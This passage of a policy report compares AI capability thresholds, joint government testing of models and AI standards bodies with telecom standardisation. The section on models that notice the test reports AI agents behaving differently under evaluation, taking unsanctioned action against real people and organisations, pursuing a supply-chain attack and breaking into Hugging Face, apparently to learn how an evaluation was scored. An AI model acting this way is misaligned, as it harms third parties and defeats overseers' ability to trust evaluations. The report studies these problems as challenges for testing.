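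Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the number manageable, but a developer could no longer be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because a rival might have just finished a bigger run in secret. A model could also drop below the threshold as training runs grew, even though it was still as dangerous as before.

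### Using compute to decide whom to test

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The safeguards would depend on the results of that review. Regulators often rely on rough filters of this kind, such as the FCC's 10 percent ownership rule for laboratories.

Using compute as a filter is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, because the developer of a harmless model only has to run a round of tests before proceeding. It is a weaker answer when the threshold misses a dangerous model, because nobody then examines that model. The threshold should therefore be set well below the level at which serious danger seems likely.

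Current laws don't make the proposal easy to carry out. A company whose model is above the EU's threshold takes on the full set of duties, including security and ongoing risk reduction, so lowering the threshold would be expensive for many companies. SB 53 is further from the proposal because it uses compute and revenue to decide who must publish a framework, not whose models need outside testing.

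The EU's power to designate smaller models is meant to catch risky models that fall below the compute threshold, but the Commission has to know about a model before it can designate it, and it doesn't expect developers below 10^25 to notify it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). An unremarkable-looking model from a little-known company would be even easier to overlook.

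Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring a short standard test for every general-purpose model above, for example, 10^24 operations, and full evaluations and safeguards only for models that did well on it. The test would cover the distilled student in the earlier example, which used 2.6 × 10^24 operations. It would still miss a model that reached the 2023 frontier with 4 × 10^23, so the threshold would need regular revision, and officials would need the power to require testing of a smaller model that worried them.

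Agreeing on how to test a model is harder than agreeing on how to count its training operations. The Commission warns in its guidelines that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods, and says the AI Office will work on a common approach if necessary. Until evaluators share one, two governments could agree on a model's operation count but get different test results on whether it is dangerous.

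## Joint testing of AI models by government institutes

In late 2024, government testers in Singapore, Britain and the United States gave one AI model the same set of school arithmetic problems in a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Singapore's first score was about 90 percent and the American score was about 96. The testers had to share their code and read the model's answers together to find out why the scores differed. The network is the nearest AI counterpart to the groups that write and check phone tests. It works on testing methods and leaves thresholds to governments and developers.

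### Ten members, without China

Institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became the network's coordinator, and its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes much of the network's news.

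The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) announced in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Engineers in 3GPP also argue for their employers, so this need not prevent cooperation. But other countries can use an American test result only if they believe that U.S. interests did not affect the score.

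The network had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026. China is not a member, although Chinese and American engineers write phone standards in the same meetings. In one exercise, Australian testers graded the Mandarin answers. The institutes can download and test an open Chinese model without permission, but they would need China's cooperation to test an unreleased one.

### One model in three laboratories

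The pilot ran in October and November 2024. The institutes chose Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and public tests that were already easy for the best models, because they wanted to learn about the process. Their teams met weekly and recorded the settings they used. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores for two of the tests:

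| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic (percent correct) | 96.2, at first 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

For the arithmetic, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. They traced the gap to token limits and to the programs that extracted the final answer from the model's text. If the limit is too low, the model can run out of space before it reaches an answer. A program that accepts only a bare number may also reject a correct answer followed by a unit. After the corrections, Singapore's error rate fell from about 10% to about 4%, so more than half of its original errors came from the test set-up. Britain's score stayed about 1.5 points below the other two, slightly more than the margins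 of error would explain. This may be because Britain used different examples.

The teams deliberately used different approaches to the reading test. The Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The American score was more than nine points higher than the British one, and no bug explained the difference. If a treaty had set a threshold of 80 on this test, the model would have crossed it in the American laboratory but not in the other two, and each team could have defended its method.

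The institutes discussed registering their methods before future tests and agreeing on how to report negative results. They also found it useful to report a range of scores from different prompting strategies. A range describes the model more accurately than a single score, but if a regulator's threshold falls within that range, it is harder to decide whether the model has crossed it.

### Ten languages and a lenient judge

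The next exercise, in the period up to February 2025, tested whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions.

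Singapore ran the tests in every language, and the other institutes helped grade the answers. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin, to see whether a slightly different computing environment affected the results. The main findings compare languages and graders rather than laboratories. On average, graders accepted 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, especially against attempts to trick them. In Japan's own test, attempts to trick one model succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English.

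The institutes used another AI model to judge the answers and then had people check its verdicts. The judge model and the people disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. The judge model often passed answers that began with a warning, even when harmful advice followed. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people found 81 unacceptable, and the judge model flagged only 41 of them. It flagged no acceptable answers in that set, so it could still help to screen answers, but its verdicts made the tested model look safer than people thought it was.

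People also disagreed with one another. When a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, only the French grader found enough detail to act on. A Canadian team pointed out that one prompt meant to test respect for copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright in Canada had expired in 2016, so copying the poem there was legal. Phone testers rarely have this problem, because the specification defines which message the phone must send.

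### Agents, tools and faulty tasks

In the third exercise, which the network published at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, the institutes tested agents, which are models that use software tools and take several steps by themselves. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not, and it had also missed the language exercise, but the testers used American code for one set of agent tasks.

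One part of the exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One model passed 46 percent on average and the other 23 percent. The scores partly measured competence, because a model could also fail by mishandling the tools in a harmless task. In Farsi, the models often got stuck halfway through harmful tasks that they finished in English. The Canadian team that graded the Farsi answers expects the models to become less safe in that language as their skills improve.

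The other part dealt with hacking. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran these tests. The others were Britain and Australia. They gave two open models, labelled E and F in the report, 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 tasks from InterCode. The institutes checked that their set-ups matched, then each varied different settings. This saved work but meant that the exercise, unlike the pilot, produced no side-by-side scores.

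The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else the institutes varied. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference in the overall analysis, partly because the models worked around the missing tool. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E's performance but not Model F's. (The report's list of key findings reverses the two models.) Other settings that limit randomness also differed between the models, so the institutes could not attribute the difference to the models themselves.

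Some tasks were faulty. One prompt gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found problems with the test computers in 40 percent of Model F's failures and 13 percent of Model E's. A better model might have worked around these problems, but Seah and colleagues accept that the scores may understate what the models could do.

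Government institutes in Singapore and South Korea published a joint test of AI agents in June 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026). They agreed on 12 office and customer-service tasks but built their test environments separately, to see whether the construction affected the findings. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. The institutes scored competence and safety separately. If an agent never sent the email that might have leaked a secret, they marked the safety question "not applicable" instead of giving it credit for caution.

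### What the institutes agreed on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists some general principles that the members had agreed on by February 2026. Testers should decide what they want to learn before they start, publish their methods, check transcripts for errors and state how uncertain their results are. They should also say whether they tried to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. The pilot teams' reading scores would probably have been closer if the teams had settled in advance which of the two to measure.

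At the Seoul meeting in July, the network, whose new name is abbreviated to NAAIMES, completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide advises outside testers on how to choose tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's abilities and keep records. The network completed it 20 months after launching, which is fast for an international body.

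But the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) covers only existing automated tests. Its stated exclusions include tests of agents, experiments on how much a model helps people do something, and the interpretation of results. These areas matter most for a capability threshold. OpenAI's Critical rating for hacking depends on what an agent can do, and its threshold for weapons depends on how much a model helps a person with basic training. The members plan to work on agents next.

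The guide also contains no verdicts on models. In the language and agent exercises, the institutes did not say which model received which score, so a poor result did not harm any developer. That suited exercises meant to improve testing methods. If a score could delay a product, developers would have reason to dispute test details such as token limits and misnamed files.

### Why a failed test proves little

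A phone tester starts from a written requirement, such as that the phone must confirm an order to change its radio settings. There is no specification for how well a frontier model should hack. The developer didn't design that ability in detail and may not know the model has it, so the tester has to discover what the model can do. One successful break-in is stronger evidence about the model's ability than one failed attempt.

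Allowing more attempts can change whether a model is recorded as solving a task. In the hacking exercise, each model attempted every InterCode task ten times. Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same on 39. A tester who allowed only one attempt could have recorded either success or failure on roughly half the benchmark.

Suppose a model can break into a test network, but succeeds on only one attempt in ten. If the attempts are independent, and *p* is the chance of success on each of *n* attempts, then:

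chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The model has a 10 percent chance of showing the ability in one attempt, a 65 percent chance in ten, and a 96 percent chance in 30. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in UK AISI's December test, 30 attempts would cost about $5,000. A criminal gang could afford that, so a laboratory that tried once and reported a failure would probably have given its government the wrong answer. An agreement would have to define whether "can break in" means succeeding usually or succeeding once in 30 tries.

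The same arithmetic makes it hard to establish that a model lacks an ability. Ten failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a success rate of up to 26 percent. To rule out a rate of 1 percent or more, a tester would need 299 failures in a row.

Even 299 failures would mean little if they all had the same cause. Both models failed one InterCode task on all ten attempts. In the case the testers examined, the agent could not download a file it needed, although the testers could open it in an ordinary browser. Those failures reflect the test computer more than either model's ability. Weak elicitation can cause the same problem, because a poor prompt or a missing tool affects every attempt.

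The token limit also affects the results. Model F completed more than half of the InterCode attempts with only 125,000 tokens, a faster start than Model E's, but Model E tended to do better with the full 2.5 million. A tester who could afford only a small limit might therefore have wrongly judged Model F to be the better hacker. Raising the limit to 5 million added almost nothing for Model E, so testers don't need unlimited tokens. They do need to check where the gains stop for each new model, since a better model may benefit from extra tokens that didn't help an older one.

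Successes can also mislead if the answers have leaked. The text developers use to train models may include published tests and their solutions, so a model can score well by recalling an answer it couldn't have worked out. Governments could use fresh material in a shared test, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, but they would have to keep writing new tasks and show that these were as hard as the old ones. Otherwise they could not compare this year's model with last year's.

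### Models that notice the test

Some AI models seem to notice when they are being tested and, unlike phones, may behave differently as a result. In the agent exercise, a model invented a false identity for a social security application, then reminded the user to treat "such simulations responsibly". Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware of the simulation, probably because some of the imitation tools were unrealistic. Baek and colleagues saw similar behaviour in 2026, even though they used realistic tools and tried to disguise the file paths and web addresses.

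Good and bad test results are both ambiguous when a model suspects that it is being tested. It may do something harmful because it expects that nobody will be hurt, or behave well because it expects to be checked.

UK AISI encountered a much more serious case in July 2026. It was testing the hacking skills of agents that had internet access and some safety filters turned off when its security team noticed unusual data transfers. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October UK AISI published a study of why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people use). If a newer model attacked less often in the same situation, testers would still have to find out whether it behaved better or had recognised the test.

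Models may also try to influence their results. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. A government that relied on another country's scores would therefore want both a description of the tasks and evidence that the model could not reach the scoring system.

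### Tests that nobody can publish

3GPP publishes its phone tests, so any engineer can check them. The institutes could do much the same with the language exercise, whose prompts are public, and the hacking exercise, which used public benchmarks. Publishing tests of more dangerous abilities is riskier. A detailed task about a biological weapon could help a reader make one, and the published task could also end up in training data.

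According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's institute has proposed a compromise in which testers would be as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test, but withhold sensitive details such as biological or hacking datasets and techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A foreign government would then know what the testers had tried to measure, but it couldn't repeat the test. Under the network's own principles, others should be able to replicate evaluations, and in February its members still considered what to share an open question.

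The joint exercises suggest some ways for institutes to share less. In the language exercise, one institute ran the tests and the others graded the answers. In a biological test, however, the answers could be as dangerous to share as the questions, and the graders would still rely on the first institute to elicit the model's full capabilities.

Singapore and South Korea's method might suit hacking tests better. Two governments could agree on the size of a simulated network, its defences and the time limit, and then each build one without showing it to the other. But two networks that fit the same description could differ greatly in difficulty, because one overlooked flaw might give a model an easy way in.

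The governments could reduce that uncertainty by first running a public test on the same open model, much as some 5G evaluators calibrated their simulators before judging new designs. If their scores differed, they could compare code and transcripts, as the pilot teams did. Matching scores would show that both laboratories were competent, but not that both would work equally hard on the secret test. A government that wanted its own developer's model to score below a threshold could run the public test carefully and put much less effort into the secret one.

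## Bodies that write AI standards

The government institutes compare test methods and leave thresholds to others. If governments wanted common capability tiers, somebody would have to draft them. Several organisations already write AI standards, but most of these so far cover how companies should manage AI projects. The standards that have spread fastest come from AI developers and let AI models work with other software.

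### SC 42: management rules and one vote per country

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created in 2017. ISO lists 59 of the committee's standards as contributing to the United Nations' development goals, including the goal on life below water.

The standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI. A company has to adopt a policy, make people responsible for it, assess the risks of its systems and keep checking that these measures work. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) cite Anthropic as an early user in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* The standard covers the company's management, so a developer could meet it whether its model can only write clumsy phishing emails or can break into a bank's computer systems.

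Other SC 42 documents define terms, give guidance on risk or describe ways to measure bias. None of those that Roberts and Ziosi discuss sets a level of dangerous capability at which safeguards must tighten. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) likewise found that standards bodies had concentrated on AI in general rather than on frontier safety. The engineers' association IEEE has a proposal, P3395, on safeguards against malicious use and rogue AI, but it is still a draft.

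Companies vote in 3GPP, but in SC 42 each participating country's national standards body casts one vote, so Singapore's vote counts as much as China's. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Some of the experts they interviewed complained that large technology companies get around the one-vote rule by placing employees on several countries' committees. Delegations from poorer countries are smaller and often abstain.

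American and Chinese experts both work in SC 42, although China is outside the institutes' network. The American standards institute, ANSI, runs the secretariat. China has a domestic committee that mirrors SC 42, and more than 100 Chinese experts are registered with SC 42 itself, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. A government that wanted China involved in drafting AI tiers would not have to found a new organisation.

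Setting capability tiers through ISO would be slow. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, and committees typically revise one every five years, whereas Anthropic published five versions of its safety framework in six months. ISO and IEC also sell most of their standards, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what a certified company has promised.

### Europe's missed deadlines

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. Under the EU's AI Act, if the European Commission approves one of the committee's standards and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a regulator who disagrees then has to prove otherwise.

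In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and law enforcement. The standards were to cover ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the committee missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025.

CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures that October. They asked JTC 21 to hand its six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work. They also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well, and to leave any comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The GSM committee had saved time in a similar way, by leaving unfinished features for a second phase, but CEN and CENELEC's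 changes reduced the opportunities to object.

The first result was EN 18286, which the organisations adopted in July 2026. It requires a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for developing an AI system and maintaining it throughout its life. SC 42 already had a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission had decided that its goals and definitions did not match the Act. EN 18286 gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was three years and five months after the Commission's request.

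The other requested standards were still in development in late October. The draft risk management standard was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November, and the German standards body DIN (2026) was selling it for €173.40 and up. Although the law set a date, the standards were not written on time, and the EU has postponed the rules they were meant to support until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

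None of this work specifically covers frontier models. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone for a standard on general-purpose models. It points developers instead to the code of practice, which doesn't carry the same presumption of compliance. The EU has a compute threshold in law and a committee that can give standards legal weight, but it has not asked the committee to specify how to test models above the threshold.

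JTC 21 has also faced questions about who writes its drafts. On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The case began with a request for the affiliations of the committee's experts. Such questions would matter even more for capability tiers, because the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that the tiers would restrict.

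### Why the telecom bodies have less influence here

The ITU already publishes performance thresholds for each mobile generation and organises outside evaluation, which makes it a natural candidate to host AI tiers. It has done some relevant work, including F.748.44, a March 2025 recommendation on benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. But most of its AI standards concern the use of AI inside networks, according to Roberts and Ziosi.

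In December 2025 the ITU, ISO and IEC held a summit on AI standards in Seoul, with more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards* lists the four commitments they made there, none of which includes a threshold or test. They promised to consider the social side of technology in their standards, study how standards affect human rights, include more kinds of people and help train them.

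Fort doubts that the ITU is the right place for AI standards. Critics have accused it of weak procedures that let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and some major American companies have stopped taking part. The ITU also has less to offer AI developers than it has to offer phone companies. ITU recognition can open frequency bands to a mobile technology, but AI developers don't need radio spectrum to release a model.

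3GPP has shown no interest in defining capability tiers for frontier AI. 3GPP (2025) reports that Juan Montojo of Qualcomm, who led its work on AI in the 5G radio link, told a conference in February 2025 that there were "no plans in sight" to specify AI models themselves. 3GPP's engineers are working on how a network operator switches a model on or off, monitors its performance and delivers it to a phone. They leave the design of the model to each company, as they do with chips.

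### Where compatibility already works

Common standards matter more for AI agents than for chatbots that only answer questions, because agents have to use other companies' software. Suppose five AI applications each need to work with 100 outside tools, such as calendars and databases. Without a shared protocol, engineers would have to write 500 connectors, one for each pair. With one, they would need 105 implementations, one for each application and tool.

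Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a compatibility standard for connecting AI applications to tools, much like the rules for exchanging signals between a phone and a mast. Companies have the same reason to adopt it. A tool that supports MCP can reach the users of many AI applications, and an application that supports it can use more tools. OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, has built MCP into ChatGPT.

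In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Bloomberg and Cloudflare also backed it. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project. By OpenAI's count (2025), more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted that format within about four months of its release, without any government asking them to.

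Nalley (2026) reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that the foundation had 146 members by February 2026, including Huawei and Lenovo. Nalley, an Amazon employee who chairs the foundation's board, says OpenAI and Anthropic had by then jointly written an extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. The two companies compete for customers, but both gain when a developer can write a tool once for ChatGPT and Claude.

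The protocol could still face a Chinese rival. ANSI (2026) reports that China published seven documents in 2026 on how agents should connect to each other. The documents are non-binding guidance, and a Chinese official stressed the need to align with international standards while promoting China's own, according to SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026). A split would probably do less damage than the one in 3G, because programmers can translate between two protocols in software without adding a second radio to every phone.

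MCP's success is weak evidence that companies would accept a limit on capabilities, because the protocol works equally well for weak and dangerous agents. It also creates a security problem, because it lets programs connect without first registering with each other, and an attacker can trick a user into granting access. Nalley says MCP's maintainers are working on conformance tests and trusted registries. They have a commercial reason to fix this problem, since customers who lose data may stop using agents, but they have less reason to protect other people from criminals who use properly working agents to attack them.

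### The Appia Foundation

On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched another body, the Appia Foundation, to write specifications for assessing AI. Appia plans to turn broad standards such as ISO's into requirements that an assessor can check, and to publish testing criteria and guidelines. Unlike ISO's standards, the specifications will be publicly available.

Appia wants companies to be able to reuse evidence. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service agent on another company's model. The model's developer would show that it met the specifications for models, and the bank would assess only what it had added. Mobile operators save money in much the same way when they accept a phone's existing certificate.

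Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 13 initial members, alongside industrial companies such as Ericsson and Siemens. Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and xAI were not among them, and neither was any Chinese developer. OpenAI's participation is a change, because the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed had described it as largely absent from formal standards work. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it now takes part in SC 42 as well.

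OpenAI hopes that Appia's specifications will help national institutions trust one another's assessments. It has proposed that evaluators disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they elicited its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. A standard form for that information would have helped the institutes in their joint tests, where differences in set-up changed the scores, but it would not define what score is too high.

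Some of Appia's members could pressure developers. Mastercard buys AI services, and Armilla AI's chief executive wants shared criteria so that insurers can price AI risks. If insurers charged more to cover an unassessed model, companies would have a reason to avoid it, much as operators refused to stock uncertified phones. Roberts and Ziosi doubt this kind of pressure would work, because so many industries buy AI that no small group of customers can dictate terms. Customers also care mostly about their own losses. A bank, for example, will worry about a model leaking its clients' data before it worries about the model helping somebody attack a power station.

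### Who should write the standard

Fort argues that government institutes are well placed to contribute to AI safety standards because they have technical staff, foreign contacts and official standing. The paper compares three possible memberships. The first is the 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, a group of American allies and partners that includes the EU. The second adds China, and the third is SC 42's worldwide membership.

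| Who takes part | Speed and ease of revision | Legitimacy | Expertise | An example of what suits the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

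Fort would use all three, with the institutes keeping the work consistent. The Seoul signatories could agree on thresholds quickly because they have similar values and attitudes to risk, and could later submit the result to SC 42. Fort expects other countries to copy a standard with the institutes' reputation behind it, though China might regard it as illegitimate.

The institutes' network is a partial test of this proposal. Its membership is close to Fort's smallest group, except that it includes Kenya and leaves out Germany and Italy. It finished its first guide in 20 months, about half the time JTC 21 needed to get one standard into force, so Fort seems to be right about speed. But the guide contains no thresholds. Fort did warn that most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff before they could set standards.

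GSM also began with a small group of friendly countries and spread across the world, but latecomers joined because they wanted cheap phones and roaming. A country that adopts somebody else's AI threshold accepts restrictions on its own developers, while much of the benefit depends on what other countries do. It might still adopt the threshold if its companies needed access to the founders' markets, but the institutes' reputation would probably not be enough to persuade it.

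Incident plans are a sensible choice for the United States and China. The two governments could agree on whom to call, and how soon, when an agent escapes its developer's controls, without revealing how capable their models are. Such a plan would be useful even if each side kept its own thresholds secret.

### What is ready for a standard

Roberts and Ziosi ask whether anyone knows enough about a subject to write a standard for it. They interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards, and took bias in language models as their case study.

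Testing for bias is fairly well understood when a program makes one kind of decision. American regulators use a four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If a program picks 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women for interview, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, so the employer would need to explain the difference.

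The test is much harder to apply to a language model. The same model might screen job applicants, write a story or advise a patient, and its bias may lie in how it describes people, which leaves no selections to count. Developers also update models often, so a certificate may soon be out of date. Nor does the test settle whether a system is legal. One interviewee said that a system built to the four-fifths rule would be illegal in Britain, which has different equality laws.

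Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies like ISO should standardise "trailing-edge" matters, where experts already agree, such as how a company manages risk. They say safety institutes and industry groups should write the detailed tests at the "leading edge" and revise them as models change. An ISO standard would then require an evaluation, and a safety institute's specification would explain how to do it.

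Roberts and Ziosi consider two alternatives. The first is that newer bodies could entirely replace the traditional ones, as happened with the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded after ISO had failed. But companies needed internet standards to make their products connect, and they have much less reason to agree on rules that protect other people. Roberts and Ziosi therefore want to keep the bodies that governments already use to support regulation. The second alternative is for ISO to work faster, but its shortcuts are still slow compared with AI development and allow less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to capture the process.

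Bias may be harder to standardize than dangerous capabilities in one respect, because people with different values can usually agree on whether a model broke into a test network, even if they disagree about how much hacking ability is acceptable. Slow approval is a bigger problem for hacking tests than for bias tests. The Astra models solved the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network in every completed run, so a committee that took 18 months to approve that network as a standard would have published a test that could no longer distinguish between the best models.

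This favours Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour, in which a stable standard covers how to run and report tests while the tasks themselves change. The working relationships for this do not exist yet. ISO's list of organisations that cooperate with SC 42 includes MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks, but no national safety institute. It also includes the European Commission, whose AI Office takes part in the institutes' network. National standards bodies offer another route. According to Indiplomacy, Singapore has made a standards proposal that builds on its own tests for language-model applications.

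### Political backing in November 2026

Even with a good division of labour, governments would still have to choose the limit. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

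The Paris Call is voluntary and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company that signed it can decide for itself when outside testing is appropriate. The operators' GSM memorandum of 1987 was also voluntary, but its signatories named the year they would open their networks, and within six months they invited manufacturers to bid for the work.

Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Officials in Brussels were also looking at a global deal now that the American midterm elections were over, according to Uuk. ISO's shortest normal timetable for a new standard is 18 months, so governments that want to meet Guterres's deadline will have to rely mostly on definitions and tests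 that already exist.

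## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The nine cases compare as follows:

| Case | Gain from agreeing | Who set the bar | Who tested | Cost of failing or staying out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | One equipment market, roaming | State operators and four governments | A French state laboratory | No access to the reserved band | 1982 to 1992 |
| 3G | Access to patents and to both camps' customers | The ITU set targets, companies wrote designs | ITU experts reviewed the designs | Lost sales | 1985 to 2000 |
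| 5G evaluation | The 5G label, and spectrum that can come with it | ITU members | Independent evaluation groups | No label, though sales could continue | 2016 to 2020, and to 2025 for EUHT |
| Handset certification | One test for many operators | Operators and manufacturers | Laboratories with validated equipment | Operators may refuse the phone | Nine months to the first certificate |
| 6G | One world market | ITU members, after a joint paper by eight manufacturers | Evaluation groups, once candidates arrive | No say in a design the firm must follow | 2023 to 2030 |
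| Company AI thresholds | Little, since each firm acts alone | Each developer | Mostly the developer | Safeguards the developer chooses | Months per revision |
| Compute thresholds | Some shared paperwork | Legislators | Developers count their own operations | Legal duties and fines | About three years from the first US threshold to EU enforcement |
| Joint testing by institutes | Better methods | Nobody, as there is no threshold | Government institutes | Nothing | 20 months to the first guide |
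| AI standards bodies | Easier legal compliance, or access to more tools | National delegations, or companies | Assessors check management, not dangerous abilities | Harder legal compliance, or fewer customers | Over three years for the first EU standard |

In telecom, a manufacturer usually joins a standards body to reach a large market, and it loses that market if its phones don't follow the standard. In AI, the joint tests carry no penalties, which come instead from laws or a company's own policy. The main exception is the Model Context Protocol, a compatibility standard.

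### Earlier comparisons

Galmar (2024), in *Achieving Global AI Governance*, offers 3GPP as a model of how a partnership can spread a technology around the world, and suggests that its seven standards bodies could lead some of the technical work on AI. But he warns that the industry paid little attention to social harm. He worked on 3G phones from 2003 to 2005, when part of his job was to read 3GPP's specifications. Engineers and regulators worried about radio waves, but he does not recall reading any document about wider risks to society. He now teaches at a university in Taiwan, where he sees students who seem addicted to their phones.

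The comparison is more useful as a warning than as an example to follow. Galmar recommends 3GPP if the goal is to deploy AI as widely as phones, and 3GPP is very good at wide deployment. But a capability limit has nearly the opposite goal, since it works when a developer holds a model back.

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) makes a broader case for using international standards to build trust between rival developers. It separates "network standards", which companies follow because everybody gains from compatibility, from "enforced standards", which companies have a reason to break. Enforced standards need an institution to create and maintain them, while network standards need one at most to create them. Fort later complained that people who call for AI safety standards often don't make clear which type they mean.

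Enforced standards can spread without a treaty. Cihon gives the example of the environmental management standard ISO 14001, which had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017. Certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility, and companies paid partly to look good to regulators. Yet Cihon admits that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems. He also expects market forces to fail for safety rules in basic research, because customers can't reward work they don't see.

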